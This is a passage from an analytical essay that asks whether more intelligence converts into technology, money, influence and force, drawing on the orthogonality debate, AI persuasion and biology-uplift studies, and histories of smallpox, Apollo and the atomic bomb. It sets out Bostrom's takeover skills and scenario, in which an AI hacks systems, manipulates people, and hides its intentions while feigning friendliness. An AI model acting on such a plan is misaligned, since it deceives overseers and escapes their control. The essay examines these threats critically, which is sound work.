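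AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are a partial solution. Every system gets the same tasks, and the score exists before the system has made any money or won anybody over, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the result. But Legg and Hutter describe a weakness in giving machines tests designed for people. When a person solves number puzzles, we can assume they can do many other things too. A computer running a collection of programs written only for those puzzles might get a respectable IQ and be "next to useless" at everything else.

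Broader tests help, but Legg and Hutter's comparison with randomness suggests that the problem won't disappear. Somebody could construct a sequence that follows a pattern and still passes every test on any fixed list of tests for randomness. They conclude that we should keep the broad concept and keep improving the tests. Benchmark scores also tend to stop at 100%, so they measure large leads poorly, and Priority is a claim about large leads. A high score is therefore good evidence of ability at the tasks tested, but weaker evidence of a general ability to turn thought into other things.

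### Does the AI argument use two kinds of intelligence?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that intelligence does not determine goals. Müller and Cannon think the first premise relies on *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second on *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Each premise may be true in its own sense, but the conclusion does not follow from premises that use the word differently.

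Müller and Cannon's case depends on what they call frames. A chess program considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside that frame and realise, for example, that it could win more often if it controlled the electricity supply. They also imagine a much stronger version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Those who warn about AI suppose that this program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its human opponent, but could not think, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, since human beings can have both thoughts and sometimes change their goals as a result.

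Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go player could consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility. But for an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so it would reject the statement as false. It also usually wouldn't change its goal after thinking about it, because it would judge the change by its present goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would produce more paperclips.

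Häggström, a mathematician, concedes that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. He also concedes that it would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then feel bound to follow, which he doubts but doesn't rule out. I find him more convincing on the narrow point, since being able to understand a moral reason is different from being moved by it. But his view that all intelligence serves some goal is partly a choice of definition, and Müller and Cannon are free to define intelligence differently.

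The useful part of their paper for the master-resource argument is its point about frames. Go programs are superhuman within one frame, but this hasn't given any of them money or allies. Conversion therefore needs an agent that can predict and steer in many kinds of situation and notice when to move between them. Häggström doesn't dispute this. Whether people should fear such an agent depends crucially on what it would want, but Conversion is only about what it could get. A machine that used its intelligence to make a fortune and then, after some moral reflection, gave it all to charity would still have turned intelligence into money.

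## How thinking turns into technology, money, influence and force

A machine that set out to make a fortune would need particular skills, and in *Superintelligence* Bostrom names the six that he thinks would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* lists them with their uses:

- *Intelligence amplification*: making itself more intelligent.
- *Strategizing*: reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
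- *Social manipulation*: winning support, getting people to do what it wants and escaping human control.
- *Hacking*: stealing computers, money and infrastructure, and again escaping control.
- *Technology research*: creating weapons, surveillance and space transport.
- *Economic productivity*: making money to spend on the rest of the plan.

Bostrom argues that an AI needn't begin with all six skills, because a few narrow ones could produce the others. A system that is good at AI research but clumsy with people could build itself better social skills. One that is good at hacking could steal money and hire engineers to build the skills it lacks, and one that is good at persuasion could talk engineers into doing it for free.

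The result of such a chain depends on the conversion rate at each step. Three conversions in a row leave an eighth of the original value if each loses half, and eight times the value if each doubles it. The first two skills on the list improve the machine or direct its other skills. The other four produce something outside it (technology, money, influence or force), and there is some evidence about the rate for each.

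### Technology and materials

Pueyo's popular piece *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems* argues that intelligence is the one fundamental scarcity. It traces the cost of food, water and trucks to four scarce things: land, raw materials, energy and human work. Pueyo argues that people have made the first three less scarce by thinking. One of his examples is aluminium, which was once so rare that royalty used it in place of silverware. Human work, he says, "is just intelligence", because machines have already taken over the jobs that needed only muscle.

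Aluminium is very common in the Earth's crust, but it is tightly bound to oxygen, and for most of the nineteenth century nobody could separate the two cheaply. The English chemist Humphry Davy tried repeatedly and failed. According to Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, Hans Christian Ørsted of the University of Copenhagen produced a tiny amount in 1825. Later chemists extracted aluminium using sodium, and an American, Hamilton Castner, found a cheaper way to make the sodium. But each pound of aluminium took three pounds of sodium at 25 cents a pound, so the sodium alone cost him 75 cents. By 1889, Today in Science History reports, he was making 500 pounds of aluminium a day and selling it for $4 a pound.

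Charles Martin Hall had meanwhile found a process that needed no sodium. He began his experiments as a student at Oberlin College in Ohio. The American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum* describes how, on 23 February 1886, he dissolved aluminium oxide in a molten mineral called cryolite and passed an electric current through the mixture in his family's woodshed. Dissolving the oxide avoided having to melt it, which was impractical with heat alone because its melting point is so high. Paul Héroult discovered the same process in France at about the same time.

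According to the Science History Institute's *Paul Héroult and Charles M. Hall*, improvements in the early 1880s cut the price of a pound of aluminium from $12 to $4. Hall's process cut it to $2, then 75 cents, then 30 cents. The last price is less than half of what Castner paid for sodium alone, so he could not have matched it however well he ran his factory. This example strongly supports the advocates' argument, because a better idea beat any amount of effort spent on a worse one. It is a little less dramatic than some accounts suggest, because Physics Today's *Hall-Héroult process* (2015) puts the fall in production cost at a factor of about a hundred, but the price fell from $4 to 30 cents, a factor of about thirteen.

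Putting the idea to use also required steps other than thinking. Hall spent years on development. In 1888 he joined Alfred Hunt, an experienced metallurgist, to found the Pittsburgh Reduction Company, which used up its first investment and continued with money from the Mellon banking interests. The company then moved to Niagara Falls, a source of electric power. According to the reaction equation in The Electrochemical Society Interface (2014), anyone using the process needs at least 1.9 kilograms of aluminium oxide and a third of a kilogram of carbon to make each kilogram of aluminium.

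Héroult's discovery makes it harder to credit cheap aluminium to one exceptional mind. He and Hall found the same process in different countries at about the same time, so the knowledge and equipment available to both probably explain much of their success, and the world would have had cheap aluminium soon enough without either of them.

Julian Simon, who called human minds the ultimate resource, believed that ingenuity would keep raw materials from growing scarcer. In 1980 he bet on it against Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who expected a growing population to make resources scarcer. Simon let Ehrlich choose the commodities, which Crossing Wall Street's *Keeping Tabs on Economic Bets* lists as copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if their inflation-adjusted prices had risen by September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if they had fallen. The world's population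 grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The result of Simon's bet with Ehrlich depends heavily on the decade, though Simon's admirers have treated it as proof that technology outruns scarcity. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, examined the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the possible bets, by a wide margin. *Better lucky than good*, a later paper in financial economics, analyzes the choice of metals, amounts and dates by treating Simon as a short seller, someone who profits when an asset loses value.

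Aluminium is better evidence for the power of ingenuity than the bet between Simon and Ehrlich, because we can trace its fall in price to a particular process. Metal prices can rise even while miners improve their methods, if demand grows faster, and recessions and new mines also move them. So we can't tell whether ingenuity succeeded or failed in a given decade from which man its prices favoured.

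Both of these cases are about what whole industries achieved over decades, whereas Conversion is about what a single agent can do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts to teach themselves a series of tasks that model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody coached either group, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

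The main outcome was whether people finished three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with the AI models finished all three (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they designed after seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 that includes no effect.

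This was a weak test because there were only nine successes in total. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes an enormous benefit unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

The participants' chat logs suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. This poses a problem for Pueyo's argument, which depends on human work being nothing but intelligence.

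AI helps novices much more when the task stays on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. (Its headline figure, that they were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds.) The two results are not strictly comparable, since the problems differ, but the contrast is large. The on-screen problems required only a correct answer, while the other task also required someone to make something with it. A superintelligence would presumably not recommend the wrong reagents and might teach far better than YouTube, so advocates can reasonably expect the gap to narrow, though lab work would still have to wait for cells to divide.

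### Money

To earn money by thinking, an agent has to find something people will pay for, produce it, deliver it, and then collect the payment and keep it. Customers already pay directly for machine thinking through subscriptions and usage charges. But the payments go to the company that runs the AI system, which spends them on chips, electricity and staff, and anything left over belongs to its shareholders. If a programmer uses the system to write a successful app, the app's buyers pay the programmer. The system receives nothing in either case. Whether it could ever get around its owners is a separate question (see the section on whether a lead in intelligence beats larger holdings of everything else).

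Software should be the easiest product for an intelligence without a body to make, since it consists entirely of text. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code that AI helps programmers write ends up as finished programs. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and combined its public records with Microsoft's data on who was using AI tools. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI in the week of adoption might have been using it privately.

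There were three kinds of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as the programmer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer. Autonomous agents work on whole assignments alone. Developers who used all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as the comparison group and made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases, which are packaged, numbered versions of a program.

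The usual comparison of 180% more activity with only 30% more releases slightly overstates how much of the gain is lost before release. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because these can't release software themselves. The 30% therefore covers only autocomplete and interactive agents, which together raised commits by 140%, so the drop from activity to releases is still steep.

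Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the later stages, where people still have to review the changes, test the program and decide when to launch it. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this human effort, so the two act as complements (see the section on when more intelligence stops yielding more).

Programs also have to find users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found a broad increase since the middle of 2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional apps may be bad, or people may take a long time to discover good ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for the argument because a smarter machine could write better apps but could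 not give people more hours to use them.

Demirer and colleagues counted software, not income, and they could not see the programs that companies write for their own use, which may be where much of the money is. Their study is also observational, and an earlier randomised trial they cite, by Becker and colleagues (2025), found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. Yet Demirer and colleagues ran several checks on their method, including placebo tests with coding tools that don't use AI, and the gains they measured grew with each generation of tools. AI very likely affects how much code people write, but it is uncertain how much of that code anyone pays for.

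A financial trader seems to avoid both the reviewers and the users, because it only has to predict prices. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI that traded well enough to collect trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close its electronic stock markets before it let one trader become so dominant, and would make buyers come to the trading floor and sign on paper. Regulators might not notice in time if the AI spread its trades across many accounts. But the second reader is right that a fortune that large lasts only while other people agree to honour it, and they would have strong reasons to stop.

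### Influence

An agent that wants influence has to reach people, hold their attention, and change what they think for long enough that they act on it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well machines do this. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

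In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A computer randomly matched participants with an AI system or a person and did not tell them which. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

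The human opponents included 87 online workers who had got through a four-round persuasion tournament with more than a thousand entrants, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift towards the position, in points out of 100 |
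|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and read what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No single human persuader was reliably better than the average AI system.

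Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. It had been writing 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took around a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its number of checkable factual claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and machine, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness.

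So the AI won by writing more, and when given the same time and space, it did about as well as the world's best debaters. Whether this counts as an advantage in intelligence depends on the definition. Producing 37 relevant claims in a quarter of an hour is a mental ability that no human has. But accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart, so the advantage seems to owe little to a better understanding of British policy or of the person the AI was trying to persuade.

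In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Both turned talk into money, though the money went to the charity.

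The researchers also paid participants about £12 an hour for conversations that typically lasted ten minutes, so each one received about £2 for listening, far more than the 21 pence raised. This is not a fair judgement on fundraising, since nobody could give more than £1, but it shows that the experiments left out the problem of getting people's attention. The researchers had bought it in advance, and a persuader outside the laboratory has to get it some other way. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that for mass persuasion, how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

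In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their political attitudes, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, participants got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they did with it. The AI was still ahead on attitudes, but one conversation had little lasting effect. People talk to chatbots repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

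The studies have other limits. The participants had signed up for online studies and were talking to strangers by text, whereas much real persuasion happens between people who know and trust each other. Nobody had to vote, quit a job or hand over savings. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the influence to go either to organisations that can afford the best systems or to the companies that build them, which can decide what their models argue for. They add that cheap persuasion might also help small charities against richer rivals. In all these cases, the influence goes to whoever directs the AI, as the earnings do.

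### Force

Thinking can produce force by inventing weapons, by taking control of other people's machines, or by getting people who already have weapons to obey.

A new weapon begins with a discovery and a design. Then people have to build and test prototypes, manufacture the weapon in quantity, train others to use it and keep them supplied. The atomic bomb is the standard example of ideas becoming overwhelming force, and it was also one of the largest industrial projects of its time (see the section on smallpox, the Moon landing and the atomic bomb). Germany's V-2 rocket flew faster than sound, and the Allies had nothing like it and could not shoot it down. But Germany first fired it at London in September 1944 and surrendered the following May. Having the best rocket engineers didn't make up for shortages of fuel, troops and aircraft.

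Biological weapons worry governments partly because they seem to depend more on knowledge and less on factories, which is why Hong and colleagues chose the tasks they did. Biologists and practised forecasters had predicted that 27% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, against 12% of those without. Both groups did far worse, and the predicted gap did not appear. A real attempt would be harder than the trial, in which the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks that nobody had to join together. But the AI models date from mid-2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

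Hacking requires no manufacturing, because it takes over machines that already exist. An attacker finds a flaw in a system's software, writes a program that exploits it, and controls the system until the owner notices. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that AI systems were quickly getting better at carrying out cyber attacks. Hacking involves fewer physical steps than any other route to force, so the argument about a machine with no body depends on it more than on weapons research. How much force it yields depends on what is connected to a network. A hacker can shut down a power station that takes commands over a network, but can't disable a rifle that has no connection. Owners can also repair the flaw, disconnect the system or unplug it, and they can use AI to look for flaws before attackers do.

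In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and acts openly only in the last stage. It therefore has to stay hidden for as long as the other conversions take.

Most people who have commanded great force did it through others who obeyed them. To do the same, an AI would need a much stronger kind of influence than Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Soldiers have to keep obeying for years, at the risk of their lives, while the people in the experiments mostly went back to their old opinions within ten months. The AI might not need many soldiers, though, if it could also command robots.

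### What the conversions use up

The amounts in the table's middle column can change, and better thinking can sometimes remove an item altogether. Hall's process eliminated the three pounds of sodium previously needed to make each pound of aluminium, though it added the cost of electricity.

| Conversion | What it uses up besides thought | What has to exist already |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry into cheap aluminium | At least 1.9 kg of aluminium oxide and 0.33 kg of carbon per kg of metal; electricity; years of investors' money | Generators, a metallurgist, willing bankers |
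| Biological knowledge into a laboratory product | Cells, reagents, weeks of work by hand | An equipped laboratory |
| Code into money | Programmers' hours for review and testing; users' time; electricity for the chips | Buyers, and an owner who can receive payment |
| Conversation into influence | The listener's time, about 14 minutes in the political experiments, and more whenever the effect wears off | A way to reach people who will listen |
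| Design into weapons | Metal, fuel, explosives, wages, failed prototypes | Factories and trained crews |
| Hacking into control of machines | The flaw itself, once the owner finds and repairs it | Connected machines that somebody else has built |

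## What smallpox eradication, the Moon landing and the atomic bomb required

Yudkowsky credits intelligence with ending smallpox and reaching the Moon. He adds that nobody who saw a film of a nuclear explosion would have guessed that humans, whom he calls "Squishy Things", had caused it. All three achievements depended on thinking, but they also depended on vaccinators, rocket factories and uranium. The historical record of each shows when the decisive idea arrived and how people spent the years that followed.

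### Smallpox

Smallpox has no known cure, only a vaccine that prevents it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*, though Yudkowsky writes that intelligence "cured" it. A doctor with a cure can help one patient without reaching anyone else, but eradication fails if a single chain of infection survives anywhere.

The decisive idea dates from 1796, when the English doctor Edward Jenner infected an eight-year-old boy with cowpox, a milder relative of smallpox, and found that this protected him. An older method used smallpox itself and killed about 3% of patients, including two young sons of George III, according to MoneyWeek's *9 December 1979*. Jenner published his idea in 1798, 169 years before the start of the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

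By the years after the Second World War, vaccination had eliminated smallpox from much of the West, but the disease persisted in Brazil, Africa and South Asia. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of global eradication in 1959 but gave it little money. Some countries eliminated the disease over the next seven years, yet in 1966 it was still killing some two million people a year. Governments then voted special funds for an intensified programme, which began in January 1967 and aimed to eradicate smallpox within ten years. In 1967 there were 10 to 15 million cases in 44 countries, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a progress report from 1977.

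The programme had better tools than Jenner. Pfizer's *Smallpox Vanquished* describes freeze-drying, which kept the vaccine stable in tropical heat, and a forked needle that let health workers scratch the vaccine into the skin instead of injecting it. The strategy also improved. Earlier campaigns had tried to vaccinate nearly everyone, but health workers now searched for each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it, which took far fewer doses. *Smallpox eradication* ranks good reporting of cases as the most important factor.

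The last naturally occurring case of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977. An international commission certified eradication in December 1979, and WHO accepted its finding in May 1980. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, puts the cost of eradication at $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. Foreign donors paid $98 million of the total, and the countries where smallpox was still spreading paid $200 million. Hundreds of thousands of health workers took part.

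The years from 1959 to 1966 are close to a test of what the vaccine could do without enough money and organisation, though the needle and the new strategy also arrived near the end of that period. Smallpox was also an unusually easy target, because the virus infects only humans and nearly everyone who can pass it on has a visible rash. In 1988 WHO resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. It had good vaccines and the example of smallpox but missed the date, partly because most people who carry polio have no symptoms.

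### The Moon

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the central idea of spaceflight in 1903. It relates the speed a rocket can gain to the amount of fuel it carries:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the gain in speed, $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ is the rocket's mass with full tanks and $m_1$ its mass with empty ones. Leaving the Earth takes a speed of about 11 kilometres per second. If kerosene exhaust leaves the engine at 3 kilometres per second, the full rocket must weigh about 39 times as much as the empty one, even ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. Fuel and oxygen make up 97% of the weight at launch, and the remaining 3% has to include the engines, tanks and crew.

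Tsiolkovsky saw that liquid hydrogen would help because its exhaust is faster, and he later worked out the advantage of dropping empty stages on the way up. The Saturn V that took Apollo 11 to the Moon in July 1969 used both ideas, 66 years after he published his rocket equation.

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a Moon landing by the end of the decade, which left just over eight and a half years. The government spent about $25 billion on Apollo, more than eighty times the cost of the smallpox campaign, and NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget in 1966. By NASA's usual count, some 400,000 people worked on the programme at its height, most of them for contractors. Many of the engines they designed exploded on test stands. In January 1967 a fire during a rehearsal killed three astronauts, and no Apollo crew flew until October 1968.

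A good idea also saved the Moon program a great deal of money. NASA's planners first meant to land the whole spacecraft on the Moon, which would have required either a rocket much bigger than the Saturn V or several launches. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, campaigned for leaving the return craft in orbit around the Moon and sending down a small lander. In July 1962 NASA adopted this plan, which needed only one Saturn V.

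The Soviet Union also had Tsiolkovsky's equation, and it put the first satellite and the first person into orbit. Its Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four launches. Soviet engineers had no stand for firing the complete first stage, so they discovered its faults in flight. They had enough clever people and theory, but less money than the American programme, and rival Soviet design bureaus competed for that money.

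### The bomb

The bomb took the least time. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium nuclei break in two when neutrons hit them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that this process, fission, releases a great deal of energy. Fission also frees neutrons, which can split more nuclei. The first atomic bomb used in war fell on Hiroshima six years and eight months after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery.

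People lost some of that time to hesitation. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), describes how in August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft a letter warning President Roosevelt. A Wall Street economist who knew the president delivered it in October, and the first government money, $6,000, followed in February 1940. Szilard was one of the ablest physicists alive and had the right idea before almost anyone in government, but he needed a more famous man's signature and a friend of the president to get a hearing.

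The turning point came from Britain, where a committee codenamed MAUD reported in July 1941 that about ten kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion. Britain had the best plan for a bomb, but according to Gosling it couldn't afford a full programme while fighting for its survival, so it gave way to American leadership and sent its scientists across the Atlantic.

The main difficulty in building the atomic bomb was obtaining the material. Uranium-235 makes up only about one part in 140 of natural uranium. Uranium's isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate them using a difference in weight of about 1%. One laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. In November 1941 an American committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 to $100 million. The three uranium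 separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had cost about $1 billion by the end of 1945.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to that date:

| Part of the project | Cost in millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly for uranium-235 | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, for plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, for weapon design | 74 | 4% |
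| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants, as a back-up | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

The US government spent about 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget on making the explosive material and 4% on designing the weapon. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than scientific research. He applies the same reasoning to Germany, whose physicists were behind, but not hopelessly, and which never started an industrial programme.

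Employment followed a similar pattern. It peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people at most. Nearly a fifth of construction workers quit or lost their jobs each month, so Wellerstein estimates that the project had hired 485,000 people in total by August 1945.

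Neither breakdown measures how much thinking the bomb required. Chemists and engineers designed the plants, and some of their problems were as hard as anything at Los Alamos. One method needed a corrosion-resistant barrier that let uranium gas through millions of holes too small to see under a microscope. But the timetable suggests that weapon design did not delay the uranium bomb. The Department of Energy's *Final Bomb Design* reports that Los Alamos fixed that design in February 1945, six months before the bomb was used. The gap was shorter for the plutonium bomb, whose design was approved in March, with plutonium arriving in quantity from May. The same account lists a shortage of physicists among the laboratory's worst problems, so more physicists would have been welcome. More machinists would have been welcome too, and the project's managers hired every civilian machinist they could find.

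Grace uses the bomb to question how much one brilliant person can add. John von Neumann, whom she calls "mythically smart", joined the project, but it still took a huge amount of work. She thinks it might have taken twice as many person-years without certain individuals, but her most likely candidates were people who managed the work. Von Neumann was a part-time consultant on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. Even if he had solved every design problem on his first day, the government would have saved at most the 4% of project spending that went to Los Alamos, and it would still have had to wait for the uranium.

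A far greater mind might have improved the other 96%. The Americans built several kinds of plant at once because nobody knew which would work, and they gave up on the centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning them. After the war, engineers in the Soviet Union developed a much better centrifuge, and modern ones need only a few per cent of the electricity that the largest wartime method used. Someone who knew in 1940 how to build one could have saved a large part of the money. As with Hall's aluminium process, a better idea would have replaced a huge quantity of other resources. A better centrifuge still would not have supplied the ore, and the project was lucky that 1,200 tons of rich uranium ore were already in storage on Staten Island.

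### Dividing the credit

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Because both claims are true, it is hard to say how much of the bomb the scientists were responsible for.

A small vaccination campaign makes the difficulty plain. Suppose a vaccinator can treat 100 people a week, with one dose each.

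| Doses | Vaccinators | People vaccinated in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 11 | 1,100 |

With 1,000 doses and 10 vaccinators, the campaign protects 1,000 people. Without the doses it would protect nobody, so the vaccine makers can claim credit for all 1,000. The vaccinators can claim the same for the same reason, and so can the truck drivers if the campaign needs trucks to reach the village. Together they would claim credit for protecting 3,000 people, when the campaign protected only 1,000. Splitting the credit equally is a convention about fairness and wouldn't help anyone decide what to buy next.

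The bottom two rows deal with that decision. With 5,000 doses, another vaccinator protects 100 more people and another dose protects nobody. The doses are still indispensable, because the campaign would end without them. An input can therefore deserve "all the credit" for a success even when an extra unit of it would add nothing. Advocates are right that smallpox would still exist if nobody had been clever, but Conversion and Priority are claims about what *more* intelligence would bring.

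Historians often handle this problem by comparing places where something happened with places where it didn't. By 1940 physicists in Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States all knew about fission, so this knowledge can't explain why only the United States had a bomb in 1945. Its spare industrial capacity and safety from bombing can explain a good deal. Intelligence is the obvious difference between humans and mice, so Yudkowsky can reasonably credit it when he compares the two. But predicting which of two governments will get a weapon first requires a comparison between countries. Anyone making an argument about machines has to explain whether they would differ from people as people differ from mice, or only as one well-staffed laboratory differs from another.

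Defenders can reply that the other inputs, such as factories and budgets, are themselves products of earlier intelligence. They can extend Yudkowsky's remark that guns don't grow on trees to Oak Ridge. Engineers thought of its pumps and magnets, and economists and officials thought of the taxes and war bonds that paid for it. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a factory as if it had nothing to do with minds.

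But the same regress applies to energy and labour. Oak Ridge ran on electricity, and its steel came from coal furnaces. The engineers who designed it, and everyone who taught them, ate food grown in sunlight, so a defender of energy can trace their thinking back to energy too. A defender of labour can trace the plant back to the workers who poured its concrete and the earlier workers who made their tools. None of these histories reaches a point where one input was sufficient by itself.

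Unlike energy and labour, ideas aren't used up. The coal burned in 1798 was gone by 1799, whereas Jenner's discovery was as good in 1967 as on the day he published it, and any number of countries could use it at once. This is a real advantage, but it belongs to knowledge that people have already recorded, which a person of ordinary ability can use. If factories and budgets are stored thinking, as the reply claims, an agent that starts with nothing is at a greater disadvantage, because it lacks centuries of that thinking.

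### Solow's seven eighths

Economists have tried to divide the credit for growth with numbers. In 1957 the American economist Robert Solow estimated how much of the rise in US output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949 came from workers having more machines and buildings to work with, and how much came from everything else. For each year he used a simple equation:

$$\frac{\Delta q}{q} = \frac{\Delta A}{A} + w_k\frac{\Delta k}{k}$$

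- $q$ is output per hour of work, and $\Delta q/q$ is its growth rate.
- $k$ is capital per hour of work, meaning machines, buildings and the like.
- $w_k$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third.
- $A$ stands for what Solow called technical change.

Suppose output per hour and capital per hour both grow by 3% in a year. The extra capital accounts for a third of 3%, or 1%, and growth in $A$ accounts for the other 2%. Solow had figures for everything except $A$, so he found it by subtraction, and economists call it the *residual*.

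Over the forty years, output per hour roughly doubled, from 62 cents to about $1.28 in constant prices. Solow calculated that $A$ had multiplied output by about 1.81. With the extra capital but no technical change, an hour's work in 1949 would have produced about 71 cents ($1.28 divided by 1.81). Capital therefore explains about 8 of the 65 cents of growth, or one eighth, and technical change explains the other seven eighths.

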